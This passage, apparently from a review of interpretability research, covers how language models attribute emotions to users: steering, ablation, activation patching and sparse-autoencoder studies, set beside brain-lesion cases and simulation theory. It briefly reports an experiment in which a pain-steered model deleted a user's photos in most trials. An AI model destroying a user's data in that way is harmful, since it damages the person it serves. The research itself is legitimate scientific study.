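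One objection is that Hewitt trained his vectors to do this, whereas a fear direction is just a difference between average activations. Hewitt rejects this objection because he sees no reason to call averages more natural, and he says that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He also concedes that some directions may be truly linear. The objection still has some force for emotion, because a search over all possible vectors can find oddities that a researcher would be unlikely to find by averaging activations from stories about frightened people. But given Hewitt's result, she can't assume linearity without testing it, so she has to measure emotion attribution at several doses and limit her claim to the range where it changes steadily.

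In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) present a learned module that they describe as steering a model's "internal emotion perception" while preserving the meaning of the text. This is the closest description in this literature to changing how a model reads someone's emotions. But the module could change which emotion the model reports by biasing it toward a different label, so trained interventions need the response-bias tests as much as simple directions do.

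### The case for steering

Steering does provide some evidence. The better results don't look like the effects of just perturbing the model strongly enough, which is how critics sometimes explain any steering effect.

An effect that grows with steering strength is weak evidence by itself, because small pushes along any direction tend to produce one. In the 3B model, the denoised valence direction moved the sentiment margin on tweets by 0.240, 0.603 and 1.214 at strengths of 1%, 2.5% and 5%, almost exactly in proportion to strength. The strongest responses to random directions were also nearly proportional, at 0.118, 0.298 and 0.590.

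Nobody can predict whether a random direction will raise or lower the sentiment margin. But when Khan and colleagues steered with each of their eight denoised emotion directions, all eight moved it the expected way. On tweets in the 3B model, joy moved it by +1.072 and sadness by −0.819. The eight directions aren't independent, because each is a contrast with the other seven, so this is weaker evidence than eight separate correct predictions would be. Still, the directions came from emotion labels on Reddit comments and worked on a different task, judging the sentiment of tweets and film reviews. The denoised valence direction also had a larger effect than all 50 random directions at every strength, in both models and on both sets of texts, which general disturbance doesn't explain.

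The pain experiments add evidence that steering can do more than promote words associated with a direction. Tagliabue and colleagues built a second pain direction from rigidly worded sentences. When they translated it directly into vocabulary, it favoured words such as "torture", "burning" and "excruciating". Yet when steered with it, 23 of 25 models wrote about much the same worthlessness and failure as under the first direction. If steering only made the favoured words more likely, the models should have written about burning instead. Later layers had turned the steering into content that doesn't appear when the direction is translated directly into words.

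Different emotions also had different effects on which button the model chose. When the choice was between deleting the user's photos and turning on a desk lamp, the 32B model deleted the photos in 83% of trials under pain, 10% under sadness, 7% under fear and 8% under random directions. The effect was specific to pain, although the "better or worse" check shows that it isn't a preference.

Steering effects that have the expected sign, grow with steering strength, and appear on material unlike the texts used for extraction are good evidence that a direction carries emotional content which later layers can use. To link the direction to emotion attribution, a researcher also has to show that steering with it changes what the model takes a particular person to feel.

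### Designs that separate reading from readiness

A researcher can steer the model only while it reads unrelated text, then stop, show it the user's message and ask about the user. *Kimi's Room*, a preliminary forum report, does this. For example, she might add the fear direction while the model reads a paragraph about parking permits and remove it before the user writes. The steering then doesn't act directly on the answer, so any effect must come through what the model retained from the earlier paragraph. She has to keep the stored activations for that paragraph, because the steering is lost if the software reprocesses the conversation at the next turn. In the button experiment, Tagliabue and colleagues prevented this by keeping each token steered or unsteered, as it was when the model first read it.

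This removes the crudest form of the confound, but a frightening tone earlier in a conversation could still make the word "afraid" more likely later. An unsteered conversation that opens with a paragraph about a frightened stranger is a useful comparison. If that paragraph shifts the model's view of the user as much as steering does, ordinary context is enough to explain the result.

A researcher can also put two users with different emotions in one conversation. Ana is waiting for her biopsy and Ben has just had a clear scan. The researcher steers towards fear only on Ben's message, then asks the model how both users feel. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model's probability of calling Ben afraid rises from 10% to 45%, and its probability of calling Ana afraid rises from 80% to 84%. In log-odds, the increase is 2.0 for Ben and less than 0.3 for Ana, so the steering has mostly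 affected the model's reading of Ben.

Percentages can make a uniform bias look like an effect specific to Ben. If steering had raised both users' log-odds by 2.0, Ben would still have gone from 10% to 45%, but Ana would have gone from 80% to 97%. Ben's rise would be 35 points and Ana's only 17 because Ana started closer to 100%. Steering Ana's message in a second run, and a neutral sentence of the same length in a third, would show whether the effect depends on whose message is steered or only on where the steered text appears.

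As with ablation, scoring choices that contain no emotion words helps. The researcher could ask which of the two would rather have company at the next appointment, with "A" and "B" as the only answers and the order swapped half the time. A direction that only promotes the word "afraid" should not favour either letter. Swapping the order matters because, as the button results show, a slightly excessive dose can leave the model choosing by position.

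The two-user design suits the shared-concept wiring, in which the model attaches a general concept of fear to a particular person. It is less useful for the own-state wiring, in which the model uses a state of its own to read users. Steering that state towards fear should make the model more likely to call both Ana and Ben afraid, but so would a bias towards the word "afraid". To distinguish these two explanations, the researcher would have to steer with an own-state direction and look at the choices without emotion words.

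## Swapping activations and tracing the path to the answer

In steering and ablation, the researcher has to choose a value to put into the model. In activation patching, she takes the value from another run of the same model, so the result depends heavily on which two prompts she chooses.

### A patch, step by step

The messages "My biopsy is finally on Thursday. I've been dreading this day." and "My biopsy is finally on Thursday. I've been wanting this day." differ only in the emotion they express. They should also have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. After each message, the model has to classify the user as scared or relieved.

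The researcher runs the model on the dreading message and stores its activations. She then runs it on the wanting message and records the answer. Finally, she runs the wanting message again, replaces the activation at one layer and token with the stored one, and lets the later layers run as usual. Suppose the log-odds of "scared" against "relieved" are +3 for the dreading message, −2 for the wanting message and +1 for the patched run. The patch has moved the log-odds by 3 of the 5 units that separate the two messages, or 60%.

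Repeating this patching at every layer and token gives a map. Two corners of the map reveal little, because patching the word "wanting" at the first layer amounts to editing the text, and patching the last token at the last layer copies in the finished answer. Between these corners, the map shows where information about emotion leaves the user's words and where it reaches the position from which the model answers.

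She can also swap only the part along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write this as

h′ = h + (p_source − p_target)v

where h is the activation in the run she is changing, v is a direction of length 1, and each p is the score of one run along v. If the biopsy message scores 9 on fear and the clear-scan message scores 3, patching from the first into the second adds 6v.

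The model produces a score of 9 when it reads about the biopsy, so later layers normally receive such values, whereas deletion and steering can both move the score outside the range found in ordinary messages. A whole activation copied from another run also has a typical norm, and its components occurred together in that run.

Swapping activations along only one direction may create a combination the model never produces, even though each part came from a real run. Suppose the two real activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the researcher patches the second into the first along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The result is (0, −1), which is at right angles to both.

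### Testing mediation with two swaps

Patching directly tests whether the effect of the user's words passes through the fear representation. The researcher combines each of two messages with the fear representation from the other, as in this invented example.

| Message | Fear representation taken from | Log-odds of "scared" |
|---|---|---|
| Dreading | Dreading | +3 |
| Wanting | Wanting | −2 |
| Wanting | Dreading | +1 |
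| Dreading | Wanting | 0 |

Putting the fear representation from the dreading message into the model's run on the wanting message moves the answer by 3 units. Holding the representation at its wanting-message value while the model reads the dreading message removes 3 of the 5 units separating the two answers. Both results suggest that about 60% of the effect passes through the fear representation and the rest through other routes.

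The two figures can differ. If both mixed runs gave +2, putting the representation in would transfer 4 of the 5 units, but blocking it would remove only 1. The fear representation could then produce the answer almost alone, but the answer would hardly depend on it, either because other routes carry the same information or because of self-repair. If a study reported only the first swap, its estimate of mediation would be 80%.

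To block the path, the researcher has to hold the representation fixed through the later layers too. If the researcher fixes it at only one layer, later layers can compute it again from the user's words, and it can still affect the answer.

### Where models gather the emotion of a text

The broadest patching study of emotion attribution is *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, by Tak and colleagues. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on crowd-enVENT, a set of about 6,800 short descriptions that crowdworkers wrote of events in their own lives. The crowdworkers also named the emotion they had felt, such as fear for "A housemate came at me with a knife."

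The prompt contained two solved examples, then a description and the word "Answer:". The researchers compared the model's probabilities for 13 emotion labels. They then took two descriptions with different emotions and copied the last token's activations across a window of five layers from one run into the other. The patch succeeded if the model's answer changed to the emotion of the description the activations came from.

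Copying the residual stream did nothing in the early layers and worked well from the middle layers onwards. Success near the end is expected, because the residual stream already contains the answer by then. The attention results are more informative, because attention moves information between tokens. In every model, patching the attention output worked only in a band of middle layers, such as layers 9 to 11 of the 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. Patching the feed-forward units, which process each token separately, worked best slightly later. Tak and colleagues suggest that attention in these layers collects emotional information from the description and brings it to the last token, where the feed-forward units process it.

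Five-layer windows give only an approximate location, since a window centred on layer 10 covers layers 8 to 12. But success in Llama 3.2 1B still peaked at layer 10 with three-layer and single-layer windows, although these narrower windows transferred the emotion less often.

Knockout experiments, in which the researchers replaced activations with zeros or with a random vector of the same length, gave similar results. Knocking out attention at layer 10 clearly reduced accuracy, and did so more than knocking out the feed-forward unit there. Knocking out attention in a later layer made little difference, even when they did it at all tokens at once.

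They also repeated the patching with a different question, asking for the first word of each text. The final layers now mattered most, so this prompt format does not always produce its answer in the middle layers. However, copying the first word requires no understanding of the text. Asking where the event took place, or who caused it, would be a better control, because it would help test whether the middle layers gather information about emotion in particular or whatever information the question requires.

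The sample also limits the result. Tak and colleagues analysed only descriptions where the model's answer matched the writer's own label, which left at least 2,700 per model. This is reasonable for studying how a model succeeds, but the remaining descriptions are probably the easier ones. They are also unevenly spread across emotions. The Llama 3.2 1B sample included 459 descriptions of anger and only 6 of shame, so the average provides almost no evidence about shame. Accuracy also starts at 100% by construction, so a knockout cannot raise it.

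The model's task is to label a described past event, not to talk with a user who is asking for help. The experiment shows how a model gets from such a description to an emotion word. It doesn't show whether the same layers are responsible when a model softens its tone for a worried user, and it doesn't vary the assistant's own situation.

Another of their experiments suggests what information the middle layers might be collecting. In appraisal theory, emotions arise from judgements about a situation, such as how pleasant it is and who is responsible. Tak and colleagues found directions for these judgements and added them at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B. Adding the direction for another person's responsibility made the model answer "anger" more often, and subtracting it made "guilt" more common. The researchers caution that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model. Still,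 the result fits the by-product wiring, in which models reach "You sound scared" largely by judging the situation.

### Six emotions as sparse features

Copying a whole attention output doesn't reveal which part of it mattered. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller units. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

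The researchers used seven Gemma and Llama models and 9,870 texts with self-reported labels for six emotions. For each emotion, they took the features most active at the last token, set each one to zero, and measured the change in the score (logit) of the emotion's label. They kept features whose effects were concentrated on particular emotions, then chose the smallest set for which zeroing more features made little further difference. This left an average of 251 features per model.

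| Emotion | Features | Mean effect per feature on the label's score | Score recovered in the restoration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.040 | 91% |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.098 | 77% |
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.563 | 80% |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.507 | 80% |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.378 | 76% |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.277 | 65% |

Fear depends on a few strong features, while disgust depends on many weak ones that often become active together with those for anger. Shu and colleagues use this difference to explain why models recognise disgust poorly. It can't be the whole explanation, because surprise has features as few and strong as fear's, yet the models recognise it worst. They attribute the poor recognition of surprise to features that become active together with those for joy.

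Removing an emotion's features at a single layer of Gemma-2-9B changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers in the earliest layers tested and up to about 80% in the last ones. Patching features from a text with one emotion into a text with another also worked better in later layers, and it worked best for fear. Patching in disgust often produced the answer "anger".

These tests show that the features influence which label the model chooses, but they are weaker evidence about how the model reads the text. The researchers selected features by their effect on the score of words like "fear", and such features had their largest effects close to the output. That pattern would also appear if many of them helped produce the word itself. The study doesn't report a control that removes equally active features picked at random, which would have shown how much of the effect came from general damage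 to the model.

The restoration test in the last column comes closer to testing mediation. The researchers removed an emotion's features at one layer, which lowered the label's score. They then repeated the removal, but at the next layer that had features for that emotion, they set those features back to their original values. For fear, removal lowered the score by an average of 1.45, and restoration brought back 1.26. The table gives 91% rather than 87% (1.26/1.45) because it averages the ratios of individual cases.

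High recovery is partly a result of the transformer's architecture. Each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place, so information deleted at one layer is also missing at the next, and restoring it there puts much of the same information back. The test provides evidence for a path from earlier features to later ones and then to the label. But the text never changes, so the test doesn't measure how much of the effect of the user's words passes through these features.

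Shu and colleagues also trained one multiplier for each feature to improve recognition. Unlike adding a fixed vector, multiplying can widen the gap between two users. If a fear feature has a value of 4 for a frightened user and 1 for a calm one, doubling it increases the difference from 3 to 6. They measured recognition with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls both when the model misses an emotion and when it names one wrongly. Average F1 over the six emotions rose from 0.60 to 0.70, and from 0.54 to 0.65 on a balanced set of texts without the words and phrases most closely tied to a label.

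The multipliers raised F1 for disgust from 0.42 to 0.68. But a baseline that steered with one direction per emotion reached 0.63, averaged over the seven models, so most of the gain may come from making the model more likely to answer "disgust". For surprise, the multipliers raised F1 from 0.32 to 0.47, while the baseline raised it only to 0.35. This is better evidence that changing these features can help a model distinguish emotions.

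### Circuits for expressing emotion

A model can also write angrily when no one in the conversation is angry. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang et al., ICML 2026) studies this kind of expression using 480 short event descriptions that avoid emotion words. The researchers told Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to reply to each event in one of six emotions, including anger and fear. In one example, the user reports a successful brainstorming session and the model has to reply angrily. The emotion expressed therefore doesn't depend on what the user is likely to feel.

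The researchers ranked neurons and attention heads by how strongly each pushed the last token towards an emotion direction. They combined the top-ranked ones into a circuit for each emotion, using at most 560 components. To test whether these circuits were enough to produce the emotions, they removed the instruction and added the activity typical of the emotion to the circuit's components. A second language model judged whether the reply's style matched the emotion. On new events, 99.65% of replies matched, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering. For surprise alone, the figures were 100% and 67.71%.

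Wang and colleagues did not ask the model what the user felt, so their circuits are evidence only about how it expresses emotion. They report that the circuits for different emotions share few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) but many attention heads (0.454). These figures compare one emotion with another, such as anger with fear, so they don't measure how much expressing fear overlaps with recognising it.

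A model's ability to express an emotion could well differ from its ability to recognise it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary steering produced the intended style more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% of the time for the four negative emotions. The researchers suspect safety training makes the model resist the steering. A model trained not to sound angry might still recognise an angry user, although they didn't test that.

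To compare how a model recognises emotions with how it expresses them, a researcher would have to locate the components for both abilities in the same model. Each feed-forward layer of Llama 3.2 1B has 8,192 neurons. If she picked the 100 most important neurons in one layer for recognising fear and the 100 most important for expressing it, chance would give an average overlap of about 1.2 neurons. An overlap of 30 would be good evidence that the two abilities share components, especially if switching those 30 off impaired both abilities and left other tasks intact.

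Even that overlap would not show that the model recognises a user's fear through a state of its own. A writer uses the same knowledge of fear to understand a frightened friend and to invent a frightened character. We would therefore expect the overlap with either the shared-concept wiring or the own-state wiring. Wang and colleagues' circuits also come from a model following an instruction to sound afraid, which is different from representing a threat to itself.

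### Calling something a mediator without blocking it

Researchers sometimes say "mediated" on much weaker evidence. One 2025 study steered a model on theory-of-mind questions, which ask what somebody believes or knows, and accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probe readings for emotional processing also changed, and the study concluded that emotional processing mediated the improvement.

The readings would probably have changed even if the model never used what the probes measure. A linear probe's reading is a weighted sum of the activation's components, w·h. Adding a steering vector a changes the reading by w·a, which is zero only if a is at right angles to w. The change may therefore reflect only the geometry of these two vectors. Even if later layers produced the change, it could be a side effect of whatever improved the answers.

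The missing experiment would keep the steering on while holding the emotional readings at their unsteered values. If accuracy fell from 46.7% to about 34%, nearly all of the 14.2-point gain would depend on those readings. If it stayed at 46%, emotional processing would be a by-product of the steering. Repeating the experiment with random directions held fixed instead would show whether the drop was specific to the emotional readings.

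### Patches that open an unused path

Even a successful patch can mislead. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three internal values, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second can affect it but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

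Now suppose x stands for the user's fear, which is 3 for a calm message and 9 for a frightened one. A researcher patches from the frightened run into the calm run along the diagonal between the first two values. The formula gives (6, 3, 3), so the output is 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, the same as if she had changed the user's fear to 9. But the patch didn't change the third value. Instead, the difference between the messages in the first value, which doesn't affect the output, changed the second value, which is normally zero.

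Deleting the direction doesn't expose the problem. Removing the diagonal part from the frightened run changes (9, 0, 9) to (4.5, −4.5, 9), and the output falls to 0, so the direction would pass simple tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. They used an automatic search to find directions that would change the model's answer when patched. Patching one such direction inside a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the layer's whole activation instead strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Doing the same for a direction in the residual stream made little difference, changing the reduction from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means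 the model preferred the wrong name on average.

The risk for an emotion claim is greatest when a researcher searches a feed-forward layer for whatever direction changes the model's answer from "relieved" to "scared". Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, so fear directions made from average residual activations are probably safer, though not immune. The researcher should also patch the whole component. If that has no effect but patching one direction inside it has a large one, the direction may be working through a path the model doesn't normally use. She should also remove the part of the direction that later layers can't read, then check that activations along the rest still differ between frightened and calm users.

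Wu and colleagues disputed the "illusion" argument in a 2024 reply. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the small network already shows part of the problem, because its three values are only one way to describe its internal space. In rotated coordinates, the diagonal carries the whole signal x to the output, while the other directions contribute x and −x, which cancel. On that description, the diagonal is the real representation and the patch worked as it should. But Makelov and colleagues argue that in a real transformer the rotation would have to mix different components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream, and they find it implausible that so many layers contain signals that cancel perfectly.

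### Several explanations for the same results

The two descriptions of the small network give the same output for every input and every intervention on its three values. Further patching therefore can't distinguish them, and choosing one requires other grounds, such as which parts of the network are physically separate. The same problem applies to a claim to have found "the" fear representation in a language model if another set of directions explains the results equally well.

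Even clear evidence that a direction mediates the model's answer doesn't show whose fear the direction represents, which is a more practical version of the problem for the four wirings. Swaps between the dreading and wanting messages can't settle this, because only the user's emotion changes. Testing a thousand more such pairs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish the wirings.

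The researcher needs a pair of conversations for which the two hypotheses predict different results. For example, a cheerful administrator could mention in one that the assistant will be switched off on Friday, and an equally cheerful administrator could say in the other that it will get more memory on Friday. She would find a direction that tracks the assistant's situation, check that it doesn't only follow whoever is speaking, and patch the activation along it from the first conversation into the second. If the model uses its own state to read people, it should now judge the second administrator to be more frightened, although his message hasn't changed. If it represents users separately, its judgement should stay the same. A direction for fear in general could also raise the judgement, so the result would support the first hypothesis only if the direction did not respond when users were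 frightened and the assistant was safe. But if the model reads users through its own state, a frightened user should shift that state too, so a direction that never responds to frightened users could not be the one the model uses to read them.

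## Where the comparison with brain lesions helps and where it fails

Psychologists and philosophers have long asked whether people read other people's emotions through their own, and some of their best-known evidence comes from patients with brain damage. Researchers who ablate part of a language model often call the ablation a lesion. The comparison is useful for designing experiments but less useful for interpreting them, because neurologists can measure what a patient feels separately from how well the patient recognises feelings in others, whereas most studies of models use one measurement for both.

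### Recognising an emotion by re-creating it

According to simulation theory, people often work out what is going on in another mind by using their own as a model of it. According to the main rival, theory-theory, they apply tacit knowledge, for example that somebody who wants a newspaper and knows where to buy one will probably go there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* illustrates the difference with an aeroplane. An engineer can predict how the plane will behave in bad weather by calculating from aerodynamics, which corresponds to theory-theory, or by building and testing a model, which corresponds to simulation.

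The philosopher Alvin Goldman's version has three stages. Lisa sees John's disgusted face, which produces a simulated form of disgust in her. She then identifies her own state as disgust, and finally judges that John is disgusted. Brain scans give some support to the first stage. Wicker and colleagues (2003) showed people videos of disgusted faces and had them inhale foul smells, and the left anterior insula was active in both cases. But this is only a correlation, and the insula might become active after the brain has already recognised John's disgust. Similarly, a fear direction might become active in a model without contributing to the model writing "You sound scared."

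Researchers can also test one prediction of simulation theory without scans or interventions. If people understand others by using their own minds as a model, they should often attribute their own state to others by mistake. A language model that reads users through its own state should make the same error. For example, if a cheerful administrator mentions that the assistant will be switched off on Friday, the model should tend to overestimate how frightened the administrator is. This error wouldn't prove the theory, since the model could also have lost track of whom the threat concerns, but its absence would be evidence against the model reading users through its own state.

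The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines simulation as the reuse of a mechanism that has some other primary function, and this fits language models awkwardly. Disgust presumably evolved to keep people away from spoiled food, and the same mechanism could later have come to be used for reading faces. A language model first learns about fear from text about other people. It has a situation of its own to which the concept could apply only later, when developers train it as an assistant. If one mechanism serves both purposes, the model probably used it to read others first. The model's reading of users' emotions could still depend on the assistant's own state, but this history gives less reason to expect it.

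### Patients who lose both

In 2005 Goldman and Chandra Sripada used what they called paired deficits to argue for simulation theory. If people recognise fear by re-creating it, brain damage that takes away fear should also take away the ability to recognise it.

Two patients became the standard examples. S.M. had lost the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, on both sides of her brain. Adolphs and colleagues (1994) asked her to rate faces on a list of emotions, and her ratings of frightened faces matched normal ratings less well than the ratings of any patient with other brain damage. Later work found that her experience of fear was abnormal too. N.K. had damage to the insula and the basal ganglia, including the putamen. Calder and colleagues (2000) found that he scored below healthy people on a questionnaire about feeling disgust and on recognising disgusted faces.

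Theory-theory can also explain these cases. The amygdala might contain both the mechanism for fear and the knowledge of what fear looks like, so that damage removes both. Goldman and Sripada thought this unlikely and asked "why should conceptual representations of fear occur in the same region" as fear itself. A single region might instead handle knowledge of all emotions, but then damage should impair recognition of all of them, and Goldman and Sripada believed the deficits were selective.

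In the chapter *Why Emotion Recognition Is Not Simulational*, Yousefi Heris disputes the selectivity. The table shows the patients he discusses who had similar damage.

| Patient | Damage | Own emotion | Recognition from faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.M. | Both amygdalae | Abnormal fear | Poor for fear, with weak ratings of anger and surprise |
| N.M. | Both amygdalae | Rarely felt fear or anger | Poor for fear and sadness |
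| E.P. and G.P. | Both amygdalae and nearby temporal areas | – | Normal |
| N.K. | Insula and basal ganglia | Reduced disgust | Poor for disgust and contempt |
| M.K. | Insula and basal ganglia | Normal | Normal |
| G.G. | Insula | Normal disgust | Normal |

E.P. and G.P. gave normal ratings to the same faces that S.M. had rated abnormally. M.K. took much the same tests as N.K. and showed no deficit. A defender could reply that the two lesions were not equivalent, because M.K.'s was in the right hemisphere and N.K.'s in the left. But larger samples also count against the idea that brain damage can impair recognition of just one emotion. Researchers once thought that Huntington's disease, which damages the basal ganglia and insula, impaired recognition of disgust in particular, but a study of 475 patients found a decline for all the negative emotions.

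These cases are stronger evidence against a separate brain region for each emotion than against simulation. One network spread across the brain could both produce and recognise several emotions. Yousefi Heris considers this reply and answers that no independent evidence supports it, and that theory-theory would explain such a network equally well. Whether people recognise emotions by simulating them therefore remains open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that simulation theorists have never said how badly damage must impair recognition to support their theory. A researcher who finds that ablation lowers a model's emotion attribution by four points likewise has no standard for judging whether the drop is large enough to support simulation.

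### Telling S.M. to look at the eyes

After more than a decade of research on S.M., Adolphs and colleagues (2005) found that she did not spontaneously look at people's eyes. Fear shows mostly in the eyes, while other emotions show more in the rest of the face. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, her recognition of fear became normal. She could also recognise fear in a voice or in a picture of a whole scene. She therefore had trouble collecting the evidence but could interpret it once she had it.

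S.M.'s deficit in feeling fear also turned out to be less complete than it had seemed. In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues had S.M. and two other women with the same amygdala damage inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation, and all three panicked. The usual explanation is that the amygdala is needed for fear of external threats, whereas carbon dioxide triggers panic from inside the body.

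Both findings suggest checks for a model. Suppose that after ablation the model no longer recognises that the user with the biopsy is scared. The ablation may have removed something the model needs to judge fear, or it may have stopped later tokens from retrieving the sentence about not sleeping. To find out which, the researcher can keep the ablation in place and have the model quote each sentence of the message before answering, which is roughly equivalent to telling S.M. where to look. If the model then recognises the fear, it had lost access to the evidence. The researcher should also give the same instruction without the ablation, because quoting may help any model, and with messages from calm users, because quoting may make a model more inclined to answer "scared".

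The carbon dioxide result shows the risk of testing with only one trigger. A model that no longer responds to a threat of shutdown after ablation may still have an own-state representation that responds to insults or to an impossible task.

### Double dissociation and its limits

A patient may recognise happiness but not fear simply because fear is harder to recognise. Mild general damage often impairs difficult tasks and spares easy ones. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient is impaired on task A but not B and another is impaired on B but not A. Difficulty alone can't easily explain this pattern, because A would have to be harder than B for one patient and easier for the other.

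Goldman describes the deficits in recognising fear, disgust and anger as double and even triple dissociations, but these are dissociations between emotions. The link he needs, between experiencing an emotion and recognising it, is an association, which is weaker evidence than a dissociation. A stroke kills whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, so it can remove two unrelated abilities that depend on neighbouring tissue.

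For emotion attribution in a model, the informative double dissociation would need one intervention that changes how the model represents its own situation without changing how it reads users, and another that does the reverse. This would be good evidence against the idea that the model reads users' emotions through representations of its own state. It would be weaker evidence that the model contains two separate systems, because a network can produce a double dissociation without having separate parts.

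In 1995, David Plaut damaged a small neural network that used the meanings of words to pronounce them. Damage in some places impaired concrete words more than abstract ones, and damage elsewhere impaired abstract words more, although the network had no separate components for the two kinds of word. Plaut also found that lesions of equal size could have quite different effects, which is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from single patients.

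Selecting which ablations to report can also produce an apparent double dissociation. Suppose a researcher tries 100 random ablations, each of which lowers the model's true accuracy to 80% on both of two tasks. With 100 questions per task, the difference between the two scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Among the 100 ablations, the largest difference in each direction would then be about 14 points. If she reported only the two ablations with those differences, she would appear to have found a double dissociation. Retesting both on new questions would expose the error.

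### Destroying tissue and removing a direction

A lesion removes everything the damaged tissue did. It can also cut fibres that only passed through the tissue, and deprive distant regions of their input. Yousefi Heris cites the neuroscientist Randy McIntosh's view that what a region contributes depends on the state of the regions connected to it. On this view, even a well-established deficit doesn't mean the damaged region has one fixed function.

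Ablating a direction removes a single pattern of activity but leaves every unit in place. In a model whose residual stream has 896 dimensions, the fear direction will usually have some component along nearly all of them, so ablating it slightly changes nearly every value. To do the same to a brain, a surgeon would have to cancel one pattern of firing across a whole region while all the others continued, and neurology has no such procedure. Setting neurons to zero, as Li and colleagues did, is closer to a lesion.

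A neurologist can see where the damage is but has to infer what the tissue did. A researcher who ablates a vector knows exactly which one she removed, but she also has to infer what it represents. Calling the ablation "a lesion to the fear system" hides this inference, because the name "fear" came from the stories she used to find the vector, not from the model's anatomy.

### Months of recovery and a single run

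Brains reorganise after damage, and patients learn to compensate. S.M. probably recognised anger and sadness fairly well because she used parts of the face other than the eyes. E.P. and G.P. recognise fear without an amygdala, which shows that a brain can eventually do this, but not that their brains recognised fear without relying on the amygdala before the damage.

An ablated model has no such period of recovery. Its weights stay fixed, so it can compensate only through self-repair within the same run. In this respect, an ablation is more like a temporary disruption of brain activity than a stroke, and Li and colleagues compare their manipulation with neural stimulation.

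Because the model doesn't recover from the ablation, a loss of attribution is easier to interpret. If attribution drops during the ablation, the model was relying, directly or indirectly, on something the ablation disturbed. But a sudden disruption can exaggerate a component's importance, because later layers receive activations that training never prepared them for. A researcher could imitate recovery by training the model briefly on ordinary text while the ablation remains in place. If the model regained its ability to read users' emotions, that would show the direction was replaceable. The training text should not contain labelled examples of users' emotions, since these would teach the task again from scratch.

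### Two measurements in a patient, one in a model

Showing a paired deficit requires two separate measurements. Calder and colleagues measured N.K.'s disgust with a questionnaire about his own reactions and his recognition of it with photographs of faces. The tests could have shown one deficit without the other, and in other patients one or both measures were normal, so finding both deficits in N.K. was informative.

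Suppose a researcher extracts a fear direction from stories about frightened people, ablates it, and finds that the model no longer recognises frightened users. She also measures the model's "own fear" by how strongly its activations extend along the same direction, and finds that this has fallen to zero. Her experiment shows only that the model no longer recognises fear in users. The zero score is no evidence about the model's own fear, because removing a direction completely always sets the score along it to zero, whatever the direction represents.

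Switching to self-report doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a researcher asks the model how it feels about being switched off on Friday, it might no longer answer "afraid" after the ablation. But the model needs the concept of fear to give that answer, whether or not it has any state to report. A person who had lost the concept of fear would also do badly on a questionnaire about fear, whatever they felt.

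This objection applies less to the human cases. N.K. had no difficulty recognising disgust from pictures of scenes, and S.M. recognised fear in voices, so both evidently still had the concept of the emotion. They had lost something narrower, which is why their deficits could be evidence for simulation. But a researcher who ablates a general fear direction in a model is most likely to damage the concept itself.

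This difference is decisive for emotion attribution. Goldman and Sripada could reasonably ask why a brain should store the concept of fear in the same place that it produces fear. In most model studies, the two coincide because the researchers use one direction for both. The shared-concept wiring is therefore certain to produce the paired deficit, so finding the deficit does not support the own-state wiring. Better random controls, more precise ablation and larger samples do not help, because none of them adds a second measurement.

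The argument would change if a researcher had a direction that tracked the assistant's situation and not the user's. The pain direction of Tagliabue and colleagues is the nearest candidate, but it seems to track whoever speaks next.

### Semantic dementia as the closer parallel

Semantic dementia gradually destroys a person's knowledge of what words and things mean. It damages the anterior temporal lobe, which many researchers regard as a hub for concepts. In 2014 Lindquist and colleagues reported that three patients with the disease could tell pleasant from unpleasant expressions in photographs of faces but did not distinguish among anger, disgust, fear and sadness, even in a task that required no emotion words.

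These patients may be a better parallel for ablation than S.M. or N.K. They had lost knowledge of emotion categories, and as a result they made coarser distinctions between other people's emotions. The explanation doesn't require them to have lost an emotion of their own. Removing a direction that separates fear from the other emotions should have a similar effect on a model. It might still recognise that the user with the biopsy is distressed, but not that she is afraid.

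The pattern of errors can show whether this has happened. In the following invented example, a model has to classify the emotion of each of 100 frightened users as one of five options.

| | Scared | Sad | Angry | Relieved | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 88 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of the fear concept | 34 | 33 | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| General damage | 28 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

Accuracy is almost equally low in the last two rows, but when only the fear concept is missing, nearly all the wrong answers are other unpleasant emotions. A fear direction computed by comparison with neutral text also includes general unpleasantness, so removing it could produce errors closer to those in the last row.

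We can't tell from the errors whether the model has lost a representation of its own state, because simulation theory doesn't specify what someone who fails to re-create fear will answer instead. Semantic dementia is also far broader than removing one direction from a model, since it erodes knowledge of animals and household objects along with emotions. Li and colleagues point out that the anterior temporal lobe is connected to areas that process sensory information. This makes it hard to tell how much of the patients' lost knowledge came from language, a problem that doesn't arise with a text-only model.

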